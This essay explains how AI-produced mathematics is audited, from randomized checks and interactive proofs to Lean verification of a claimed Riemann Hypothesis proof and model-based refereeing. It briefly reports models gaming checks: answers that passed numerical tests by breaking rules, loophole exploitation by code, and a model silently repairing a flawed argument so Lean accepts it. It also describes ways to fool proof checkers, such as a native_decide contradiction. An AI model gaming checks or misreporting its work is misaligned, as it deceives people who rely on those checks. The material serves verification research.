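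The announcement did not say how the search worked. Egan and colleagues verified the matrices and then studied their structure. They found that the matrix of order 668 is built from four sequences of 166 signs, arranged in a known pattern with a border four entries wide. At five of the other orders, the sequences are unusually regular, which suggests that the search was limited to such sequences, but they found no such clue at 668. Anyone can therefore verify the matrix with certainty, although little is publicly known about the method. A failed search is much less useful to an auditor. No Hadamard matrix of order 2,396 is known, and a model that searches for one without success provides no checkable evidence of whether one exists.

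### Checking a product without multiplying

For larger objects, even a direct check may take too much computation. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. The auditor picks a vector r whose entries are randomly 0 or 1, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is the right product, the two always agree.

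Suppose a model claims that the product of A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]] is [[19,22],[43,51]]. The last entry should be 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but the claimed product times r is (41, 94), so the claim is wrong. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and the error goes undetected because the zero removes the second column from the calculation. Of the four vectors with entries 0 or 1, (1, 1) and (0, 1) reveal the error and the other two don't.

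Each round misses a wrong product with a probability of at most 1/2. If the claimed product is wrong, the difference D between the true and claimed products has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Multiplying row i of D by r gives d times rⱼ plus a sum that does not involve rⱼ. At most one of the two choices for rⱼ can make this total zero, whatever the sum is. The probability that 20 independent rounds all miss the error is therefore at most 1 in 1,048,576.

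For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take at most six billion. Wrong products pass so rarely that the model's accuracy hardly matters. Even if only 5% of its products were right, about 18 in a million of the accepted ones would be wrong. But the auditor must draw the vectors after receiving the product. A model trained against the fixed vector (1, 0) could get the whole second column wrong and still pass. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded decimals, the auditor has to allow small differences, so some small errors will pass.

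### Follow-up questions that a wrong answer cannot survive

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised this idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker tests one answer from a program, and may run the program on other inputs to do so. It should almost always accept if the program is right on every input, and almost always report a bug if the answer being tested is wrong. It should also need much less time than the program, so that it can't just solve the problem again in the same way.

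One example is a program that decides whether two networks, G and H, are the same apart from the labels on their nodes. If the program says yes, the checker can ask it further questions to work out which nodes correspond, and that matching is a certificate. If it says no, the checker secretly flips a coin to choose G or H, scrambles the labels of the chosen network, and asks the program whether the result matches G. If G and H differ, a correct program's answer always shows which network was chosen. If they are the same, the scrambled network gives no information about which one it came from, so the program has a one-in-two chance of passing each round and about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20.

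Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, replace the program with a prover that may lie and may be far more powerful than the verifier. For every true claim, some prover must be able to convince the verifier, and no prover should have more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

A method called sum-check shows how this is possible. Suppose a prover claims that 2x + y + 3xy adds up to 10 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 9. The verifier asks for the total over y alone, as a formula in x. The correct formula is 7x + 1, which gives 1 and 8 when x is 0 and 1. Those add up to 9, so sending it would expose the false claim. The prover has to send something else, perhaps 8x + 1, which gives 1 and 9 and so adds up to 10. The verifier then picks a random x between 0 and 100 and checks the formula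 there, working with remainders after division by 101. Two different straight lines agree for at most one of those 101 values, so the check will almost certainly expose the false claim. With 50 variables, there would be about a quadrillion cases to add up, but the verifier would need only 50 such rounds and one evaluation of the original formula.

To apply this to a language model, the model must be able to act as the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For 1,071 and 462, the answer is 21 and the proof is the pair of multipliers −3 and 7, which satisfy −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must therefore divide 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. The verifier only has to check the equation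 and confirm that 21 divides both numbers.

The model gave the right divisor about 99% of the time, but after training on sample proofs it could prove only about 60% of its answers. Further training with rewards from the verifier raised this to 78%, and sample proofs that included the intermediate steps raised it to 96%. The verifier rejects a correct answer if the model fails to prove it, but it never accepts a wrong answer, whatever the model does. Getting a verifier in the first place is harder. Greatest common divisors have a precise definition and a known proof format, but nobody has either for the question "Is this shadow on the lung harmless?" Debate between models is one attempt to get similar guarantees for less formal questions.

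### How many open problems have the gap

In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) describe HorizonMath, a set of 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved, chosen because their answers are easy to check. Each answer must be a definite object that a simple program can test, and each problem must resist standard algorithms and come from real research. AI agents compiled a long list of candidates, which human experts then cut down.

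The problems call for an object nobody has found, an improvement on the best published result, or an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal. A program can fully check answers to the first two kinds. For the third, it compares the formula with up to 20 known digits, which is strong evidence but not proof, because unequal numbers can agree to more digits than that. For example, e raised to the power π√163 is not equal to the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744, but differs from it by less than one part in 10²⁹.

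A model can also easily match the digits by cheating, for example by writing a program that computes the decimal numerically instead of finding a formula. Wang and colleagues forbid such shortcuts and use another language model to look for them, though this check can make mistakes. In one setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 problems legitimately and produced 50 answers that passed the numerical comparison but broke the rules. For the best setting, the paper gives the number of problems solved as 13 out of 113 in one place and 15 in another. The models found six new results in total, and domain experts verified all of them.

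*OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) objects that the vast majority of open problems have no such gap, because they require proving a general statement. The checking programs can also be faulty. In July 2026 a similar benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, dropped two problems because their checkers were not reliable enough, and it estimates that 10–40% of its problems cannot be solved in the required form.

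The first objection is the most serious, and the Jacobian conjecture shows why. The conjecture was a general statement that happened to be false, so three polynomials and two points could disprove it, but no such example could have proved it if it had been true. An auditor may therefore not know whether a question has an easily checked answer until the answer arrives.

Adamczewski instead requires a formal proof of either the conjecture or its negation. OEIS Open contains 492 conjectures about integer sequences, written in Lean. The best model tested on the full set settled 147 of them with a budget of $50 per attempt, and the best result on a random subset of 100 was 44%, with a budget of $200. Requiring a formal proof makes an answer easier to check than to find, for any statement that someone can write in Lean. But most of these conjectures have probably received little attention, and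 Adamczewski thinks at least some of the Lean versions probably don't match what the mathematicians meant.

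## Checking a proof that no human can read

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis runs to 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), and he does not claim to understand all of it. He released it on 20 November 2026 with a four-page note and no readable version. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes him explaining that a written proof would have been a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". His own attempt at one had passed 250,000 pages.

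The note outlines the idea. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who proved an analogous result in an easier setting in 1969. Stepanov's argument relies on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. But Alpöge took his account of Claude's part from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". No referee could judge the proof from this outline, so mathematicians and Lean developers ran a series of programs on the code, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public record of the results.

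### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, in the programming sense, and a proof is a value of that type. Suppose the statement is "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true". A proof of it is a function that takes any proof h of "P and Q" and returns a proof of "Q and P". One such function returns the pair (h.2, h.1), where h.1, the first half of h, is a proof of P and h.2, the second half, is a proof of Q. The pair therefore has the required type, "Q and P". If the function returned (h.1, h.2) instead, the pair would have the type "P and Q", and Lean would reject the proof.

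The program that compares the types is called the kernel. Subramanian (2026), in *Lecture 14*, describes Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. These terms are functions and pairs like those above, often deeply nested. People usually write short commands, such as "ring" for routine algebra, and other programs turn them into terms. A faulty command may fail to produce a term, or produce one that the kernel rejects, but it can't make a wrong term right. The same is true of a language model that writes the commands.

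The kernel only confirms that a proof proves its statement, so somebody still has to read the statement. The one for the Riemann Hypothesis is short. The zeta function takes a complex number s. When the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and a standard procedure extends the function to other values of s. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann Hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. In Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, the statement is roughly this: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

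The sum has no finite value at s = 1, but every function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib gives ζ(1) a conventional value. The condition s ≠ 1 stops that value from affecting the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described this formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* about twenty months before Alpöge's release, so nobody wrote it to suit his proof.

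### What each check rules out

The first step is to compile the code. Lean builds the proof terms file by file and passes them to the kernel, and it reports an error if a file is missing or a step fails. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities that dozens of people compiled the library without errors. But an author can still cheat. Writing "sorry" in place of a proof causes only a warning. A Lean file can also contain a program that runs during compilation and could register a theorem without passing it to the kernel.

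Replaying the files catches theorems that bypassed the kernel, because it sends every compiled theorem through the kernel again. All 175,187 files passed, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Replaying the whole proof as a single file took longer. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that this check was still running on 22 November, although the previous day's joint statement had already listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had examined the full proof. The statement may have been referring to the file-by-file replay.

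The next check lists the axioms, which are the statements the proof assumes without proving. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why this is necessary. The security company found a mismatch in a Lean function that extracts part of a text string. When the starting position is extremely large, the function's mathematical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. A command called native_decide let the company use the compiled result in a proof, and so prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean 4.33.1 marked the proof with its usual blue check marks. However, the list of axioms contained an extra entry for native_decide alongside the three standard ones. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

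For the Riemann proof, Sutherland found only the three standard axioms. This rules out a leftover "sorry", which would appear in the list of axioms. It also means the proof does not assume the Riemann Hypothesis under another name, or rely on compiled code as the false Fermat proof did.

All of this would be worthless if the kernel had a bug that let it accept an invalid proof. Researchers who set out to prove the kernel correct found one such bug, which has since been fixed. Sutherland therefore also ran checkers that other people had written separately. Head Topics reports that one, nanoda, took about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, took just over three. A third, lean4lean, accepted every file, though five passed only after he raised a limit on the number of steps.

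These checkers are not fully independent, because they all implement the same rules. If those rules allowed a contradiction, every checker could accept the same false proof. The joint statement addresses this by citing formal proofs, relative to set theory, that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, cannot accept a false proof.

A valid proof might prove something other than the intended statement. For example, an author could define a term called "RiemannHypothesis" that means 1 = 1. To rule this out, the community wrote a file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Sutherland also tested whether other statements equivalent to the hypothesis follow from the proof. This helps test the definition itself, since a subtly wrong zeta function would probably not have the expected consequences.

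In 2002, Jeffrey Lagarias found a well-known equivalent of the Riemann Hypothesis that can be stated without complex numbers. Let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly if, for every whole number n above 1, the divisors of n add up to less than H + eᴴ ln H. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and H + eᴴ ln H is about 28.3.

Finally, the auditor has to allow for hostile source code. Compiling a Lean file can run programs inside it, so cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code can spoil the verification or destroy files. This risk is plausible when a model wrote much of the code, because models have been known to exploit loopholes when a program scores their answers. The checkers therefore worked from an export of more than 61.5 billion bytes that lists definitions and proof terms and contains nothing to execute. According to ENTER.CO, a rebuild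 on a computer with no network connection reproduced the export byte for byte.

The export also greatly reduces what the auditor has to trust. Even if the source code had corrupted the export, the checkers and the tools that compare the statements would have examined the corrupted version. A false pass would therefore require an export error that leaves the statement intact and that no checker detects.

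### Trusting the rules themselves

The guarantee is relative to set theory. Most mathematicians work, at least implicitly, with a list of axioms about sets called ZFC. Lean's rules are slightly stronger. They correspond to ZFC plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Earlier work had shown that Lean's rules are free of contradictions if and only if this extended version of ZFC is.

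Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, point out that consistency is not enough. If ZFC is consistent, one can add the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction, but the new system proves something false. They therefore prove that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean if and only if it is provable in ZFC with the added large cardinals. Lagarias's inequality is such a statement, once the logarithms are written as limits of fractions. So a mathematician who accepts these axioms has no reason to distrust Lean's logic in this case, and one who doubts the large cardinals can at least say exactly what they doubt.

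### When the code and the paper differ

Alpöge published only code, which avoided the question of whether the code supports a paper's argument. In September 2026 OpenAI published both a paper and code for a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof concerns blow-up in a fluid under an outside force, where a flow that starts out smooth stops being smooth after a finite time. Liu puts the Lean code at about 230,000 lines. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this code gives no assurance that the paper's argument is right.

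They begin with a simpler example. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A user's proof of this relies on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) = 1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it silently switched to the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean accepted the theorem, so someone could wrongly conclude that the user's argument was correct.

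This is expected if the only test is whether the code compiles. The model revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and when the original argument is wrong, repairing it is often easier than getting a faithful translation to compile, which may be impossible.

In OpenAI's proof, one mismatch concerns an equation on a two-dimensional repeating surface. Given a function F, a lemma in the paper limits the size of the solution and its first m derivatives in terms of F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest theorem in the code needs m + 5. The numbers come from breaking F down into waves of frequency k:

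1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
2. Solving the equation can multiply a wave by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|ᵐ.
3. That leaves 1/|k|³, which adds up to a finite total in two dimensions, where any power above 2 is enough.

The code assumes one more derivative than the paper's lemma and ends with 1/|k|⁴. On this count, the paper's lemma looks correct too. The functions are smooth (they have derivatives of every order), so the code's weaker version may still be enough for the rest of the proof.

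The other mismatch is more substantial. To show that two solutions must be the same, the paper bounds an expression involving the difference in pressure, citing a published theorem for one step. The code proves a different bound, which also depends on how steeply the difference in velocity varies, and uses an easier theorem instead. If OpenAI had misapplied the published theorem in the paper, compiling the code would not have revealed it.

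Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the code establishes the theorem. Liu describes the dispute as one about whether the formal statement matches the informal one, but both of these examples concern intermediate steps. OpenAI describes its code as containing "formalizations of the results presented in" the paper, and the code could fit that description while proving those results differently. Someone who only wants to know whether blow-up occurs can therefore rely on the code after checking its main theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the pressure estimate in other work also has to check the paper's proof of it.

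Finding such differences by hand takes a lot of work. GPT-6 Astra identified each of these two in just over three minutes, but the researchers had told it which passage they suspected, so this doesn't show that it would find them unaided.

### No program can translate everything faithfully

Translating a whole text, with all its definitions and arguments, is harder than getting one theorem to compile. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. For one book, Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, but a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues examined it and couldn't find one statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mostly with other AI models.

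Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide in every case whether a faithful translation exists. Their example is a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every natural number n, then no smallest exception exists and r is undefined. A faithful translator would have to detect this and refuse to translate the passage.

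Suppose the equation is x + y = n. It always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so the book's n does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives n = 0 and r = 1, and the identity becomes 4 = 1 + 2 + 1. The code compiles even though the textbook's remark is about a number that does not exist.

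To decide in general whether n exists, a program would have to find out whether an equation has a solution for each value of n. David Hilbert asked in 1900 for a method that would do this for all polynomial equations, and no program can. Even with a hypothetical device that could answer the question for any single n, the program would still face an endless search through the values of n. Deciding whether the textbook's number exists is therefore strictly harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop. Bastounis and colleagues also state a stronger version, in which faithful translation is harder than any problem in a standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems.

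The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because it applies only to a translator that must give the right verdict on every text, so one that is allowed to answer "I can't tell" is not covered. It also doesn't prevent anyone from checking one particular statement, and the Riemann Hypothesis is a single sentence in terms that experts have examined for years. The example is more useful as a warning about default values. Lean returns 0 for the smallest member of an empty set and for division by zero. Anyone reading a formal statement should look for such functions and check whether the default could make the statement easier to prove.

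### The prize problem and the missing numerics

Reports differ on whether OpenAI's result answers the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Navier–Stokes problem. Liu says the result is not the unforced Millennium Problem, while ENTER.CO describes it as part of a solution. The official description, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the institute in 2000, requires a proof of any one of four statements. Two are that smooth solutions always exist when there is no outside force. The other two are that solutions can break down, and these explicitly allow a smooth force, with conditions on the force and the starting flow.

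A forced blow-up can therefore qualify under the official wording if it meets Fefferman's conditions. An auditor would compare each condition with the assumptions in the Lean theorem. One can still reasonably find the unforced problem more interesting, because a force lets the mathematician choose the push that makes the fluid break down.

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a proof of blow-up *without* a force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu wrote about it later that month, nobody had independently checked it, and the pair had not yet released the numerical part. So two proofs that shared a co-author, a release date and a proof language had very different standing.

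Proofs of this kind often use a computer to find an approximate solution and then show that a true solution must lie close to it. Ordinary rounded arithmetic is not good enough for this, so the program has to carry lower and upper bounds through every calculation, just as 1.41² = 1.9881 and 1.42² = 2.0164 prove that √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42. If the missing part of this proof plays that role, the published code may show only that blow-up follows if certain numerical bounds hold. An auditor could then find those bounds among the theorem's assumptions or in its list of axioms, but without the numerical part, outsiders could not tell whether they hold.

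### Correctness and understanding

The debate over proofs that nobody can read began long before language models, with Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the Four Colour Theorem. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* that mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it from beginning to end. Nobody could do that with this proof, so he concluded that belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment, the computer's run. The philosopher Paul Teller replied a year later that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof.

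Formal proof has weakened Tymoczko's argument without entirely answering it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the Four Colour Theorem in Coq, a system similar to Lean, so people no longer had to trust a program written specially for the 1,834 cases. They still have to trust that a computer ran a checker properly, but many people can repeat the run with different checkers on different machines, which makes it a far better experiment than the one Tymoczko wrote about.

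In 1994 the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy reflected a desire to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt about the theorem. Mathematicians now make much the same complaint about AI. In a declaration of September 2026, which Bastounis and colleagues quote, 25 Fields medallists describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has spent years formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's 13-million-line formalisation of the theorem, which took eleven days. People already had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that they understood, but they don't have one for the Riemann Hypothesis.

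A correct proof can be useful even if no one understands it. Freedom Bunker gives the example of a standard formula that predicts about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion and is off by only 38,262. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, the formula's error for primes up to x is less than (√x ln x)/(8π) whenever x is at least 2,657. For a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million. A proof of the hypothesis would let anyone use the formula, with this limit on its error, for numbers far too large to check by counting, without knowing how the proof works. It would also remove the condition from the many other theorems that begin "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true".

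If nobody understands a proof, however, it is hard to tell what else its method can prove. Alpöge's code also proves the hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not for wider families. According to Freedom Bunker, he expects a broader version, the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, to follow "with more time", but no checker can confirm that until somebody writes the proof in Lean. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports mathematician Hector Pasten's view that a correct *and understood* proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics whose connections are so far only partial.

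The Clay Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no error, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He has also released a draft explanation of the methods. The draft will need ordinary refereeing because, as with OpenAI's paper, it could contain a mistake even though the theorem is correct.

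## Having other models referee or argue over an answer

Most arguments have no formal proof that a small program can check. Of the main results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, only about 42% had a Lean proof in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to read the rest, and few are qualified. An auditor can save these readers some time by having other models referee an argument, or by having two models argue over it before a judge.

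### One judge, many votes

In the simplest design, one model receives the question and a proposed answer and gives a verdict. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests models on randomly sampled conjectures, the judge receives the conjecture, the paper it came from and the proposed proof. It can call the proof verified or invalid, report a counterexample to the conjecture, or answer "inconclusive", though not merely because the proof is difficult. A proof is invalid if it contains a false step, misses a case, uses circular reasoning or proves only a weaker statement. The judge is told that an invalid proof doesn't make the conjecture false.

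A single verdict depends partly on the random draws in sampling, so auditors often ask the judge many times and count the votes to reject. With 16 votes, a strict auditor could reject a proof after one vote against it, and a lenient one only if all 16 agree. A stricter threshold passes fewer wrong proofs but rejects more right ones. More votes give a better estimate of how often the judge would reject a given proof, but they don't change that rate. If the judge rejects a certain right proof 60% of the time and a certain wrong one 40% of the time, then with a thousand votes on each, the right proof will almost certainly get more votes to reject.

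*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds of check. Its 500 questions were selected from about three million that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The topics range from mathematics to half-remembered science-fiction novels. The validators look for factual and logical errors in an answer, and test whether one can work back from the answer to the question. They may repeat each check or ask the model to reconsider its verdict. They combine the verdicts by majority vote, by requiring unanimity, or by running the checks in sequence and requiring the answer to pass each one before the next.

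Requiring a panel to be unanimous before accepting an answer screens out more wrong answers but also rejects more right ones. Suppose each of three checks passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, requiring all three to pass an answer cuts the share of wrong answers accepted from 30% to 2.7%, but raises the share of right answers rejected from 10% to 27%.

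Nobody could grade the validators on questions without known answers, so the researchers instead used 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test. Models of increasing strength answered these questions and then judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. As model strength increased, accuracy at judging rose faster than accuracy at answering. The researchers found a similar pattern on 30 Stack Exchange questions that had accepted answers.

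This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If a model gets 20% of the questions right, a judge that rejects every answer is right 80% of the time. The surrogate questions are also ones that somebody could answer, and unsolved questions may be hard for other reasons. The best model's answers passed validation on 15% of the 500 questions, or about 75, and people then confirmed that some of these answers were correct. The researchers use the term "validator" rather than "verifier" because it is meant to rule out wrong answers before a person reads the rest.

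### Testing a solution on neighbouring questions

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a correct solution to a hard problem should help someone solve similar problems, so a judge doesn't have to give a verdict on the solution itself.

1. An expert writes one or two neighbouring questions, which use the same idea and have known answers.
2. A model reads the original question and one candidate solution, and then attempts a neighbouring question.
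3. A program compares the result with the known answer, and the model makes many more attempts.
4. The candidate's score is the share of attempts that succeed. With m neighbouring questions and T attempts at each, the score is the number of successes divided by mT.

One of their problems asks for a number associated with a group of symmetries called D₈. This number is the count of certain subsets of the group, known as left cells, and equals 11,504. One plausible wrong solution reduces the problem to counting left cells, but then counts the group's irreducible representations instead and arrives at 170. A neighbouring question asks for the same number for another group, E₇. A model that imitates the wrong solution will count irreducible representations there too, and its answer will differ from the one the auditor already knows.

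Son and colleagues tried this on 70 research-level problems, each with nine model-written solutions, four right and five wrong. A random pick would be right 44% of the time. When gpt-oss-120b graded the solutions directly, its top choice was right 67.2% of the time, and using the neighbouring questions raised this to 76.3%. The researchers ran the direct grading 64 times per solution to match the new method's computation, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. But with Qwen3-235B, one of the other models, the new method ranked fewer of the right solutions in the top five than direct grading did.

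This approach needs neighbouring questions with known answers, which may not exist for a question far from anything people have solved. The researchers paid about $600 for each problem with its variants and reference solutions. The score also measures whether a solution's method is useful rather than whether its answer is right. A solution with a sound method and an arithmetic slip in its last line could still help a model with every neighbouring question.

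### One model proposes errors and another confirms them

A human referee usually suspects a step first, then works out whether it is wrong. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) give these two jobs to separate models. They reason that finding an error means searching the whole proof, while checking a suspected error means examining one claim. (Fan Nie is the first author of both this paper and *UQ*.) Their procedure, OSVerify, has four steps.

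1. A model splits the proof into two consecutive parts, and splits each of those in two again. Together with the whole proof, this gives up to seven pieces.
2. For each piece, the proposer reads the full problem and proof and lists possible errors in that piece.
3. The validator takes one proposed error at a time and calls it unreal, minor, or substantial, which means serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times for each error.
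4. The proof's score is the largest share of "substantial" verdicts that any error receives. The auditor rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose the proposer finds three possible errors, and the validator classifies them as substantial in 2, 5 and 13 of 16 runs. The score is the highest of these fractions, 13/16 or about 0.81, so a threshold of 0.75 would reject the proof. Using the maximum makes sense because one fatal error invalidates a proof. It also means that a correct proof is rejected if the validator wrongly confirms just one of many suspected errors, so the validator has to be good at dismissing false ones.

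The developers worry more about rejecting a right proof than accepting a wrong one, because right solutions to hard problems are rare. They therefore first limit the share of right proofs rejected, then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. They tested OSVerify on three sets of proofs with known verdicts, without giving the models the reference solutions. They deliberately used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the model doing the judging. The table gives the percentage of wrong proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the right ones.

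| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, single judge | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |
| gpt-5-mini, single judge | 0 | 66.3 | 0 |
| gpt-5-mini, 16 votes | 58.1 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9 | 85.7 | 60.0 |

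Putnam100 contains problems from a university competition, Hard2Verify contains solutions written by models, and FirstProof-Eval contains research-level problems. A zero means the single judge rejected more than 5% of the correct proofs, so the only permitted policy was to pass everything. The trained validator was trained on labelled errors, including some from other Putnam problems, so its large gain on Putnam100 is less impressive than its smaller gain on FirstProof-Eval.

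Even on FirstProof-Eval, where OSVerify did worst, it could save experts a useful amount of reading. If one proof in ten is right, they would read about five proofs that OSVerify had passed to find each right one, compared with seven after voting. OSVerify also beat voting on this set when both used the same amount of computation.

All these figures come from the developers, who chose each threshold using the same proofs they report results on. An auditor would have to choose the threshold beforehand, and the false-alarm rate on new proofs could be higher. The sets are also small. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 correct proofs, so the 5% limit permits one false alarm, and one in 35 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%.

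### What model referees found in real papers

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. They report that it found nontrivial mistakes in all eleven that OpenAI's own models had missed, and that human experts confirmed these mistakes. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, gives the same account. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

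Confirmed errors in eleven papers are good evidence that OSVerify can find real mistakes. But since every paper contained one, the exercise can't show how often the tool would reject a sound paper. It also shows that a mistake in a proof is weak evidence against the theorem, since the developers say all eleven results are correct despite the errors. As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, it matters whether the audit concerns the theorem or the written proof.

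One error can spread through related work. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, which form 372 families of related results, because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Fourteen revisions repaired proofs, corrected claims and clarified assumptions. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit discovered the problems, while Infobae's later article says that the withdrawals came after experts detected a significant error.

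Three withdrawals out of 722 is only 0.4%, whereas OSVerify found mistakes in eleven out of eleven preprints. The two figures count different things, because a mistake doesn't lead to a withdrawal if the author can repair it or nobody has noticed it. Andrew Sutherland, who also kept the record of checks on the Riemann proof, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious. Human review has been slow. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty number theory manuscripts soon after the release, considered seven relevant, and found that only one had a formal proof.

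Repeated reviews by strong models can also miss an error. *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) describes using AI to prove a 1971 conjecture that a certain whole number attached to an elliptic curve is always 1 or −1. The authors found that the models' first claimed proof established only a weaker statement. After the models had produced a full draft, Chi ran twelve independent checks with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and none reported a mistake.

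Liu then ran OSVerify on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OSVerify found a false claim in the draft, that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers, a number system in which most numbers are not rational. The claim affected three places in the proof, and OSVerify suggested a fix. Another run, with GPT-6 Astra, found nothing more.

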